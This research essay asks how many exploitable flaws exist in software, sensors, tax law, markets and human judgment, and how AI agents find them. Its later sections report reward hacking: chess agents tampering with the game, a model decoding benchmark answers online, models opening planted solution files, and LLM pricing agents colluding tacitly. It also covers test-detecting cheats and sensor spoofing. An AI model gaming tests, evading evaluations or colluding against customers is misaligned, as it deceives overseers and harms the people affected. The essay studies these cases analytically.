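Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND figures measure how often flaws became public, not how often another secretive group found them. Böck objects that nobody could calculate the true rate of rediscovery without access to every group's zero-days.

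Even an accurate rate would not settle the debate, since Ablon and Bogart accept that a small overlap could mean either that vulnerabilities are dense or that they are very hard to find. If flaws are dense and easy to find, a moderately capable AI agent that looks for one will probably succeed. If they are sparse and well hidden, most agents will fail, but a more capable model might suddenly find flaws that had survived years of inspection.

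### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some frogs, mark them, release them, and later count how many frogs in a second catch are marked. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed using the method to estimate the number of vulnerabilities.

Suppose one search of a program finds 100 flaws, and an independent search finds 80, of which 4 were among the first 100. The first search had found 4 of those 80, or 5%. If it found the same share of all the flaws, then 100 is 5% of the total, which is 2,000. In general,

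N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 100 × 80 / 4 = 2,000,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each search found and m is the overlap. The searches found 176 different flaws between them, so about 1,824 would remain.

The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap. With 2 flaws in common, the estimate would be 4,000, and with 8 it would be 1,000. Geer recommends a formula that works better for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives about 1,635.

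A larger problem is that the method assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 2,000 flaws, 200 easy to find and 1,800 hard. Two searches using similar methods each find 40% of the easy flaws and 1% of the hard ones, or 80 easy and 18 hard. About 32 flaws turn up in both searches, nearly all of them easy. The formula then estimates the total at 98 × 98 / 32, or about 300. This is far too low because both searches miss nearly all the hard flaws, which are most of the total.

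Different methods can cause the opposite error. If one team examines only the code that handles images and another only the login page, they will find no flaws in common even if the software has few, and the estimate will be much too high. Ablon and Bogart suggest that this may partly explain their low rates of overlap, because private groups and public researchers often look for different flaws with different techniques.

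AI makes it more common for people to search for flaws with the same methods. In an April 2026 statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the developer Willy Tarreau said that the security list for the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, was getting 5 to 10 reports a day, up from 2 or 3 a week about two years earlier. He said most of the new reports were correct, but that every day the list now received reports of the same bug from different people, which had never happened before. A kernel maintainer posting as greg k-h (2026) also described different groups reporting the same flaw within days. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports that Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed researchers who run the same AI tools on the same code.

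Applying capture-recapture to two such searches would estimate how many flaws current AI tools can find, not how many exist. Patching is more useful if attackers' models tend to find the same flaws as defenders' models, because it then removes many of the flaws an attacker would have used, provided users install the fixes before an attack.

### What AI-run searches have found

Public databases add far more vulnerabilities each year than they used to. ICAT, the database Rescorla used, added 1,307 in 2002, and CVE, the main public catalog, added about 48,000 in 2025. Much of the increase comes from more software and more people reporting flaws, so it is weak evidence of how many flaws a typical program contains.

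Searches by AI provide better evidence because they can examine old, well-studied code with a new method. In August 2025, Google announced that its system Big Sleep had found 20 flaws in popular open-source software. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave companies access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to check important software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including at least one in every major operating system and browser (Anthropic, 2026). By late May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

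While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The earlier count probably reflected mainly the limits of the earlier search, since Firefox is unlikely to have become ten times less secure within two versions. The same may be true of other programs that people considered nearly free of flaws.

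Anthropic also runs its own search of open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals on a dashboard. These are the figures for November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, who look after the software | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

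The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. At that rate, about 35,800 of all the candidates would be real. However, the firms prioritized the findings that looked most serious, and the others may be less reliable. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reported findings directly to maintainers without the firms checking them.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, was skeptical of the May figures and thought there was "something fishy about the data". He also rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. The November dashboard partly addresses this last criticism by listing published advisories, which outsiders can check, for software such as OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. For unpublished findings it gives a hash, a short code computed from the details, so anyone can later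 confirm that Anthropic has not altered them. But most of the candidates still have no public details, and only 12% of the reported flaws have a known patch.

Even if the final number turns out to be much lower, these searches are strong evidence that widely used software contained many serious flaws that people had missed despite years of inspection, but much weaker evidence about how many remain.

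### From a flaw to a working attack

Intruders cannot exploit most programming errors. Geer (2019) combines an estimate of 40 flaws per 1,000 lines of code with the security company Veracode's figure of 0.1 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, which would make one flaw in 400 a vulnerability.

Many vulnerabilities are not usable either. A common type is the buffer overflow, where a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. In principle, an attacker could use it to overwrite other data or take control. But as Ablon and Bogart explain, the attacker may have no way to send anything that reaches the faulty code.

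This affects the AI searches too, because Anthropic counts a bug as confirmed if it is real, even if users cannot normally reach the code or the maintainers do not regard it as a security problem. In *Documentation*, a proposed change to the kernel's rules for reporting bugs, Tarreau (2026) wrote that most of the extra security reports from automated tools should have been ordinary bug reports.

Reviewers also lowered some of the severity ratings. By May, they had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094, or 62% of those assessed, were high or critical.

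Some of the flaws were certainly exploitable. Mythos Preview built a working attack on wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The attack would have let someone forge the certificates that identify websites, so a fake bank site could have looked genuine. OpenAI's agents also turned flaws into a working attack on Hugging Face.

Once human experts find an exploitable vulnerability, they often have a working exploit fairly quickly. The median time in the RAND collection was 22 days. The collection contains only successful exploits, so it can't show what share of vulnerabilities people tried to exploit and gave up on.

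An agent may not need to discover new flaws. Ablon and Bogart note that many, perhaps most, offensive operations use vulnerabilities that are already public. Some flaws are never fixed because nobody maintains the product. When a developer releases a patch, a system remains exposed until its owner installs it. The number of flaws an agent can use at a given time therefore depends both on how well developers wrote the software and on how well people maintain their systems.

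### Fooling sensors

Some weaknesses in sensors come from how the device turns a physical effect into a number, so a software audit would not find them. Researchers have demonstrated several on real hardware.

A small gyroscope measures rotation from the movement of a tiny vibrating structure. Sound at the right pitch can shake this structure and make the gyroscope report rotation that is not happening. Son, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, tested 15 models and found that 7 were sensitive to sound below 30 kilohertz. When they played the sound at two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes, one drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. The speaker was very close to the gyroscope, but the researchers calculated that a much more powerful speaker could work from about 37 meters away.

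Accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, have a similar weakness. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) used sound to distort the readings of 75% of the 20 models they tested and to control the readings of 65%. With a $5 speaker, they made a fitness tracker count thousands of steps that nobody had taken. This resembles exploits of outcome measurement in simulated tasks, which raise the score without achieving the intended outcome.

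With cameras, the weak point is often the software that interprets the picture. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their classifier misread the sign in every laboratory image and 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car, though they had designed the stickers for that particular classifier. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried existing attacks of this kind on commercial cars. Some worked every time against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested. This is partly because many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so an attack that hides the sign only briefly may have no effect.

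Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and an attacker can interfere with it by firing a laser at the sensor. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks Against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*, built equipment that tracked a moving car and aimed a laser at its lidar from up to 110 meters away. They hid an object from a car traveling at 60 kilometers per hour, with a success rate of at least 96%. The method worked even on recent lidars that mark their own pulses to detect false ones, but it required knowing the timing of the sensor's scan.

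People designed all these attacks, usually after studying the sensor in detail and building special equipment. Like the Michigan traffic study, the experiments show that flaws exist, but they don't show that an agent with some other goal would look for them. An agent would also need a way to act on the sensor. A robot with a camera can turn or block its own lens, for example, but a program that only schedules deliveries can't shine a laser at a car.

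### Defenses and machine-checked proofs

Defenders do not need to find every flaw if an intruder who exploits one still faces other barriers. Ablon and Bogart advise them to assume that someone will get in and to design systems that limit the damage. Anthropic recommends measures that work even when a patch is late, such as secure default settings and requiring a second form of identification at login. In the Michigan traffic signals, a hardware unit similarly limited what an intruder could do by blocking conflicting green lights.

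AI can also speed up patching, although the people who check and install fixes now limit the pace. By May 2026, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down. Companies using another Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this difference is largely because open-source projects usually depend on volunteers, who receive the reports through a coordinated process. This suggests that the best-funded systems could become much safer while neglected ones improve little.

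Formal verification is an alternative to fixing flaws one at a time. Programmers write a specification, which states exactly what the software must or must not do, and then prove mathematically that the code meets it. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. A valid proof covers every input the specification allows, including inputs that no tester or attacker has thought of. If a proof rules out a class of errors, it no longer matters how many such errors similar programs contain.

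The main obstacle to proving software correct has been the labor required. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to greatly reduce this labor. He argued that proofs suit language models because mistakes do no harm when the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again.

The prediction soon looked accurate. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found. For a library for RISC-V computer chips, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from the library, which carry out one sequence of instructions at a time, cannot crash with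 a memory error on any input up to a set size.

This is the best available reply to the claim that complex software will always have another flaw, but it does not show that the library is secure in every respect. The proof for the RISC-V library does not cover larger inputs or programs that run several sequences at once. A program without memory errors can also still give the wrong person access. For example, an agent could get administrator rights because someone had set the permissions too generously.

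A proof also relies on a description of the machine. If the proof assumes that the compiler and processor behave correctly, an error in either can break the guarantee. Krakovna and colleagues describe this failure of abstraction. Verification makes the remaining assumptions fewer and more explicit, so people know where to look for errors, but it does not remove the problem.

Program size also limits formal verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers widely used programs of under 200,000 lines the less risky targets for verification projects, and recommends other measures that can scale to larger programs. Proofs about software don't stop a gyroscope from responding to sound, although designers can shield it or compare its readings with those of other sensors. They also don't cover loopholes in laws or errors of human judgment.

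### Why nobody can yet compare the two densities

These counts don't show whether real systems have more or fewer exploitable flaws than simulators. Flaws per 1,000 lines of code, the natural unit for comparison, would treat very different errors as equal. Euler's method takes only a couple of lines but affects every fast movement in a simulated world, and one missing permission check can expose every booking at a gym.

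Software vulnerabilities and simulator errors are also counted differently. Security researchers record a vulnerability when it could help an intruder, even if nobody ever uses it. A physics error usually gets attention only after a program has scored well by exploiting it, and no public catalog like CVE lists the rest. Whether an error is exploitable also depends on how the program is scored. For example, false energy that makes a simulated swimmer faster doesn't help if the swimmer is scored on staying still.

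A fairer measure would be the chance that an agent, given an ordinary task and a fixed number of attempts, finds a way to score well without doing the task. In Q*bert, the agent apparently found the blinking-platform bug in about one run in six. To get a comparable number for real software, researchers would have to give the same agent the same number of attempts on a copy of a working system and check how it earned its score each time.

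## People, rules and markets as exploitable systems

Laws, markets and human judgment also have weaknesses, though no public catalog lists them the way CVE lists software flaws. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) argues that people exploit these weaknesses in much the same way they exploit flaws in software. He defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. The hacker follows the system's rules but defeats their purpose, at the expense of some other part of the system.

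### Tax law as code

Schneier's main example is tax law, which he compares to a program that takes a person's finances as input and produces the amount owed. US tax statutes fill about 2,600 pages, and regulations and rulings bring the total to about 70,000. Like software, this text contains bugs, and only some of them are vulnerabilities. A 2017 law unintentionally taxed benefits for the children of dead service members at the rates for trusts and estates, so some bereaved families received surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. Nobody could use that error to pay less tax, so Schneier counts it as a bug but not a vulnerability. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" was a vulnerability, because companies used Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to exploit how several countries' laws interacted and move profits to places with little or no tax.

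Schneier (2023), in *A Hacker's Mind*, calls the accountants who look for such loopholes "black hat" hackers. A reader commenting on *New Book*, Schneier's post announcing the book, objected that a loophole that survives an audit or a trial is a legitimate part of the rules, and that the accountant simply understood them better than the officials did. Schneier agreed, and answered that hackers likewise understand code better than its developers do. But the objection shows how hard it can be to say what purpose a tax loophole defeats. The designer of a simulated walker can say what they wanted, whereas hundreds of legislators may have voted for a tax law for different reasons.

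Schneier distinguishes an AI that someone instructs to find loopholes from one that exploits them inadvertently while pursuing another goal. He considers inadvertent exploitation more dangerous because people might never learn that it had happened. It is also the kind most relevant to the exploitability view.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2015, regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests. Its engineers had programmed the cars' computers to detect a test and switch on the full emissions controls only during it. On the road, the cars performed better but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to Schneier, this went on for more than ten years, until scientists at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road, where the software did not detect the test.

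An optimizer could arrive at the same design without anyone intending it. Suppose a search scores engine software on performance and rejects any version that fails the emissions test. If running cleanly reduces performance and the software can detect the test, the best-scoring version will run cleanly only during the test. It would exploit how the outcome is measured, and it would work on a real car.

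People wrote Volkswagen's software deliberately, so the case is evidence that the emissions test was weak, not evidence of what an AI would choose. Schneier thought an AI might cheat in this way because it would not understand what cheating is. That reason is less convincing now, because current language models can explain what was wrong with Volkswagen's conduct.

### Software that sets prices

Sellers in a competitive market keep prices down by undercutting each other. Agreeing to stop breaks competition law in most countries. But if each seller separately learns that undercutting is unprofitable, customers face the same high prices without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

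*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI pricing software affected competition among German gas stations, where it became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article with the same title, explain that the team inferred adoption from four signs, including how often a station changed its prices and how fast it reacted to competitors. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the signs shifted abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

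A station that adopts the software may differ from others in ways that also affect its profits. To reduce this problem, the team predicted each station's adoption from how many of its brand's stations had adopted. They estimated that the software raised the margin between price and cost by about 15%. At a margin of 8 cents a liter, for example, that would add 1.2 cents to the price.

The effect was much stronger where stations had competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just predicting demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted the software than where none had. Harrington (2024) quotes the team's finding that margins in these markets rose only if every station adopted it. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, which reduces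 the benefit of cutting prices.

This evidence comes from a working market, but nobody outside the companies could inspect the software. Clark and Ershov say there is no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any firm they mention, and the data do not show whether competing stations used the same program.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, could observe much more because they built the market themselves. Two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. In each round, each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The agents' main instruction was to maximize long-run profit. Nobody told them to cooperate or that their competitor was a computer program, and they could communicate only through their prices.

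In the simplest version, each unit costs 1 to supply, and seller 1's sales at prices p₁ and p₂ are

100 × A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1), where Aᵢ = e^(4(2 − pᵢ)).

Working through this formula shows why an agent might avoid undercutting:

| Prices | Seller 1's profit per round | Seller 2's profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.93, as one owner of both firms would | 34 | 34 |
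| Seller 1 cuts to 1.65, seller 2 stays at 1.93 | 41 | 19 |

If seller 1 cuts its price, it earns about 7 more for one round. If seller 2 retaliates and both end up at 1.47, each then earns about 12 less per round than before. An agent that expects retaliation therefore does better by keeping its price high.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Prices generally settled above the competitive level under both. Prices were higher when the agents were warned against actions that "undermine profitability" than when they were told that a lower price usually sells more. To test whether trying to avoid a price war contributed, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A newer model, GPT-5.2, also priced above the competitive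 level.

The agents chose a harmful method that nobody had suggested. It was a hack of the market in Schneier's sense, with customers bearing the cost, rather than specification gaming against the agents' owners, who wanted profit and got it. The market was simulated, but the mechanism does not depend on an error in the simulation, and the German stations show a similar pattern with real customers. Earlier experiments had produced such prices with simpler learning programs that needed long and costly training. GPT-4 needed no extra training, so lack of practice offers less protection here than it does with a robot.

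### Loopholes in statutes

Schneier expected the ambiguity of most human rules to protect them from AI for some time, because an AI would need the rules in a form it could compute with. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype that exposed a tax loophole by exploring a formal model of the law, but translating legal rules into such a model was the main bottleneck. A loophole found this way might also come from a mistake in the translation, which would make it much like a simulator exploit.

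Language models can work directly from the legal text. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme collected 36 known US tax schemes and gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, but not the steps. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working scheme in 11 cases and Claude 3.5 in 7.

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a shared investment fund and two financial contracts, one of which gains exactly what the other loses. The fund sells the losing contract while the taxpayer owns most of the fund. Other investors then put in money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, and the fund sells the winning contract later in the same tax year. Suppose one contract loses $100, the other gains $100, and the taxpayer's share falls from 90% to 10% between the sales. The taxpayer reports a $90 loss and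 a $10 gain, for a net loss of $80, although the fund broke even on the two contracts.

The models were poor at recognizing schemes that would not work. When the researchers altered each of the 36 schemes so that it clearly failed, Claude 4 still rated 20 of them viable. GPT-4o also did poorly in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), detecting a known inconsistency in US tax law under only one of three prompting strategies.

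*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tested whether models could find legal flaws that would disrupt a government. Its real example is a clause in Australia's constitution, in force since 1901, that bars dual citizens from parliament. In 2017, some members turned out to be dual citizens under other countries' laws without knowing it. The deputy prime minister had to resign, and the crisis lasted about 18 months. For the test, lawyers planted subtle flaws in existing statutes. The best of six models found 10% of them, with a margin of error that included zero.

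These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The researchers also told the models to look for schemes or flaws. The results therefore show that the weaknesses exist and that models can sometimes find them, but not that an agent would look for them while doing something else. Claude Opus 4.5 did find a loophole in an airline's policy during a customer service test, which is closer to inadvertent exploitation.

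### Changing people's minds

When a person approves or grades an agent's work, their judgment is part of how the outcome is measured. Several experiments have measured how far AI can shift people's opinions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in surveys of 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

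Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

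| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points, compared with a non-political chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a non-political chat, AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

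The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. Its effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later.

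These participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of it. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

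The hidden persuasion shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a fuller, three-question scale, the hidden persuasion had a detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's views vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason is that 40% of the people assigned to the persuasive version never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. But this explains only part of the gap. Being assigned to that version raised the share of people with at least one persuasive exchange by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for those people, still far below 0.36. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing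 to keep using it.

The two experiments are compatible, because one measures the effect of a sustained argument and the other measures how rarely a covert persuader gets to make one. An agent asking its supervisor to approve an action is closer to the open conversation, since the supervisor has to read the request. Requiring short requests might help, and a supervisor can also check facts and records that were not available to someone discussing a policy in a chat. Researchers instructed the AI to persuade in both experiments, so the results show that an AI can change people's opinions, but not that an agent would choose to manipulate someone to get its work approved.

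### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A physics engine carries out whatever its code permits, but a judge or an official can refuse to read a rule literally. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that many tax schemes have enough legal basis to avoid penalties but would fail in court. Officials can also repair a rule as they apply it. Nick Levinson, another commenter on Schneier's post, described an elections board that filled in a gap a statute had left in a school district's boundary. A list of loopholes in the text of the law therefore overstates how many would work.

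This protection has limits. It works only if someone notices the scheme, and taxpayers who use weak schemes hope nobody audits them. Some rules also leave little room for interpretation, as Australia's politicians found. An official can reject a false deduction but has no obvious rule to apply when two pricing programs stop undercutting each other. Clark and Ershov write that adopting such software independently would not violate competition law in most jurisdictions.

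A loophole is also usually slower and riskier to test than a trick in a simulator. A tax scheme may take years to fail and may bring a penalty, but a gas station can change its price several times a day and see how sales respond. Schneier expected AI to find its first hacks in financial systems, where rules and results are easiest to express as numbers, and the pricing results fit that expectation.

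Institutions respond to flaws in their rules at very different speeds. When US taxpayers tried to get around a new limit by paying their 2018 property taxes early, the tax authority ruled on the practice before the end of 2017, but Congress took two years to repeal the 2017 change that had raised taxes on bereaved military families. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* adds that the people who run a system sometimes adopt a hack that benefits its users, making it an ordinary part of the rules. Schneier worries that these responses, which developed when people found loopholes at a human pace, might not keep up with an AI that found hundreds.

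Regulators could use AI to look for loopholes before others exploit them, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues have shared their 36 schemes with researchers at the US tax authority. For pricing software, Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities test programs in simulated markets before companies use them, to see whether the programs punish rivals for cutting prices. The simulation would need to be hard to distinguish from a real market. Otherwise, a program could pass by behaving differently during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

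## Finding loopholes by trial and error and by foresight

A loophole in a tax law or a flaw in a web server matters only if an agent finds it. The sliding walker and the box-surfing seekers found their exploits by accident, after many attempts in simulators where failure did no harm. An agent that can work out where a system is likely to be weak needs far fewer attempts, and the system's owners may see no failures that would warn them.

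### What blind search costs

Suppose an exploit needs k particular actions in a row, and the agent chooses among b actions at each step. An agent that picks at random gets the whole sequence right with probability 1/bᵏ, so it needs about bᵏ tries on average. With 10 actions to choose from, a four-step exploit takes about 10,000 tries and an eight-step exploit about 100 million.

The agent needs far fewer tries if each correct step earns some reward, because it can then learn the k steps one at a time, at about b tries each, for a total of k × b. It also needs fewer tries if it knows enough about the system to choose correctly at each step with some high probability p, because the average number of tries is then (1/p)ᵏ.

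| Steps in the exploit | Blind tries, 10 actions per step | Tries if every correct step earns reward | Tries if the agent is 90% likely to choose each step correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 100 million | 80 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 120 | 3.5 |

The seekers that Baker and colleagues trained began surfing on boxes after 380 million episodes. That would be enough tries for a blind search of between eight and nine steps with 10 possible actions at each, but the seekers faced a much larger search. An episode lasted 240 steps, and at each one an agent chose how to push, how to turn, whether to grab and whether to lock. Grabbing and locking alone allow four combinations per step. Even counting only those, 380 million blind tries would typically find a fixed sequence of only about 14 steps, since 4¹⁴ is about 268 million.

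The seekers did better than that because many slightly different movements would have worked, and because they had already learned parts of the exploit. They were using ramps after about 100 million episodes. The hiders learned to lock the ramps away 10 million episodes later, and the seekers learned box surfing after a further 270 million. A simulator can run this many episodes quickly. In the researchers' default setup, training covered 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours. At that speed, 380 million episodes take about four days.

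The last column of the table assumes that the agent understands the system correctly. If an exploit depends on a step the agent would never consider, its knowledge doesn't help, and random variation may find the exploit first. Someone reasoning about Q*bert probably wouldn't have proposed the hops that made its platforms blink, and Thompson's evolved circuit relied on physical effects that digital designers deliberately ignore. Foresight should therefore be best at finding flaws that resemble known ones.

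### Exploits that models worked out by reasoning

In 2025, Bondarenko and three colleagues told language models to win against a chess engine. According to *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), the agent had access to the full code, and a language model evaluated the record of its actions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, often tampered with the game without any hint that they should. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tampered with it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

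A chess program stores the position of the pieces as data, and an agent that knows this can change the data instead of finding better moves, without needing any practice games. But access to all the code made the weak point unusually easy to see. The comparison between models also does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because developers train reasoning models with much more reinforcement learning, so these models may have been more inclined to cheat as well as better at working out how.

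In a test called τ2-bench, a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline whose policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 got around this rule in two ways. Sometimes it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". At other times it noticed that the policy let any passenger change cabin and let passengers in higher cabins change flights, so it upgraded the customer and then changed the flight.

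With 10 kinds of action available, a blind search for that two-step route would take about 100 tries, each with a customer waiting. Claude found it by reading the policy. The grader counted a refusal as the correct response, so taking the route lowered the model's score, and rewards from this grader could not have taught the model to take it. Anthropic does not say how often this happened, but it saw the behavior in several successive versions of the model, without telling them to look for loopholes.

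Whether the model did anything wrong is debatable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the upgrade route as a legitimate way to help a distressed customer, whereas the company's more technical account describes a gap between following the letter and the spirit of instructions. Once someone had noticed the problem, the remedy was simple: testers reworded the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, and the model stopped using the loopholes.

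Claude Opus 4.6 went outside its assigned task when Anthropic tested it on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answers online and decoded them. Anthropic documented two successes and sixteen failed attempts, all in separate runs.

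Those are counts of attempts, so they do not show how often the model tried. Only one attempt in nine succeeded, so having the right idea was usually not enough. However, a failed web search usually sets an agent back very little. If each attempt independently has a one-in-nine chance of success, six attempts are slightly more likely than not to include a success.

### Search guided by prior knowledge

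Some agents combine both methods, practicing many times with guidance from a model trained on human data. Dharna and colleagues recount an example from the dungeon game NetHack. Researchers trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and gave the agent extra reward for whatever a language model rated as progress.

The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts without leaving the first level. It hunted for a certain monster, ate it and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes every monster's appearance change at random. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit in the same environment. The researchers suspected but did not prove that guidance from the language model had led the agent to explore more of the game.

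Prior knowledge can also keep a search away from an exploit. In Minecraft, an agent that had first learned from videos of human players found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. The agent collected the reward but could not use the item. A version that had first learned from videos of only the first few minutes of play did not come to rely on the glitch, perhaps because it knew better how to craft the item properly.

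### Several games before the first hack

Language models still use trial and error after training, but over a handful of attempts instead of millions. Roth and colleagues tested this with text-based games. They gave the model a small file system alongside each game and planted hacks in it, such as a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the game's code. Because the researchers had planted the hacks, a program could detect exactly when a model used one.

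In one experiment, each model played 20 sequences of ten Wordle games and remembered the earlier games in each sequence. The hack was to open a hidden file containing the answer. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before first opening the file, and after that they almost always opened it again. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never opened it.

A delay before the first hack does not by itself show learning. A model with a fixed 20% chance of opening the file in each game would take five games on average to do so, and would still have only a 20% chance of opening it in the next game. The models repeated the hack almost every time, so the first success changed what they did afterwards. This need not mean that they became more willing to cheat, because a model that knows where the answer is can find it again with a single command.

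Other results from the same games fit the calculation about search effort. Roth and colleagues varied how hard the solution file was to reach. At the easiest level they told the model where it was, and at the hardest they encrypted it and stored the key elsewhere. Models hacked less as the hack became harder. They generally hacked more as the game became harder, which made honest play less likely to succeed. An explicit ban reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

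The full test covered 12 models and 21 games, with three games in each sequence. On average, models used a planted hack in 17.2% of sequences. The rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Some of this may have been curiosity, because the standard instructions required models to follow the rules of the game but did not specify which files they could read, and opening the solution file counted as a hack. The models' written reasoning is better evidence of intent, because in some cases the models acknowledged the rules and dismissed legitimate alternatives before using the hack.

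### Learning to game a score during training

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* provides a before-and-after comparison using text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid-based tests from 2017. Some of these tests have both a reward that the agent receives and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. The prompt shows the grid and the available moves but does not explain the goal.

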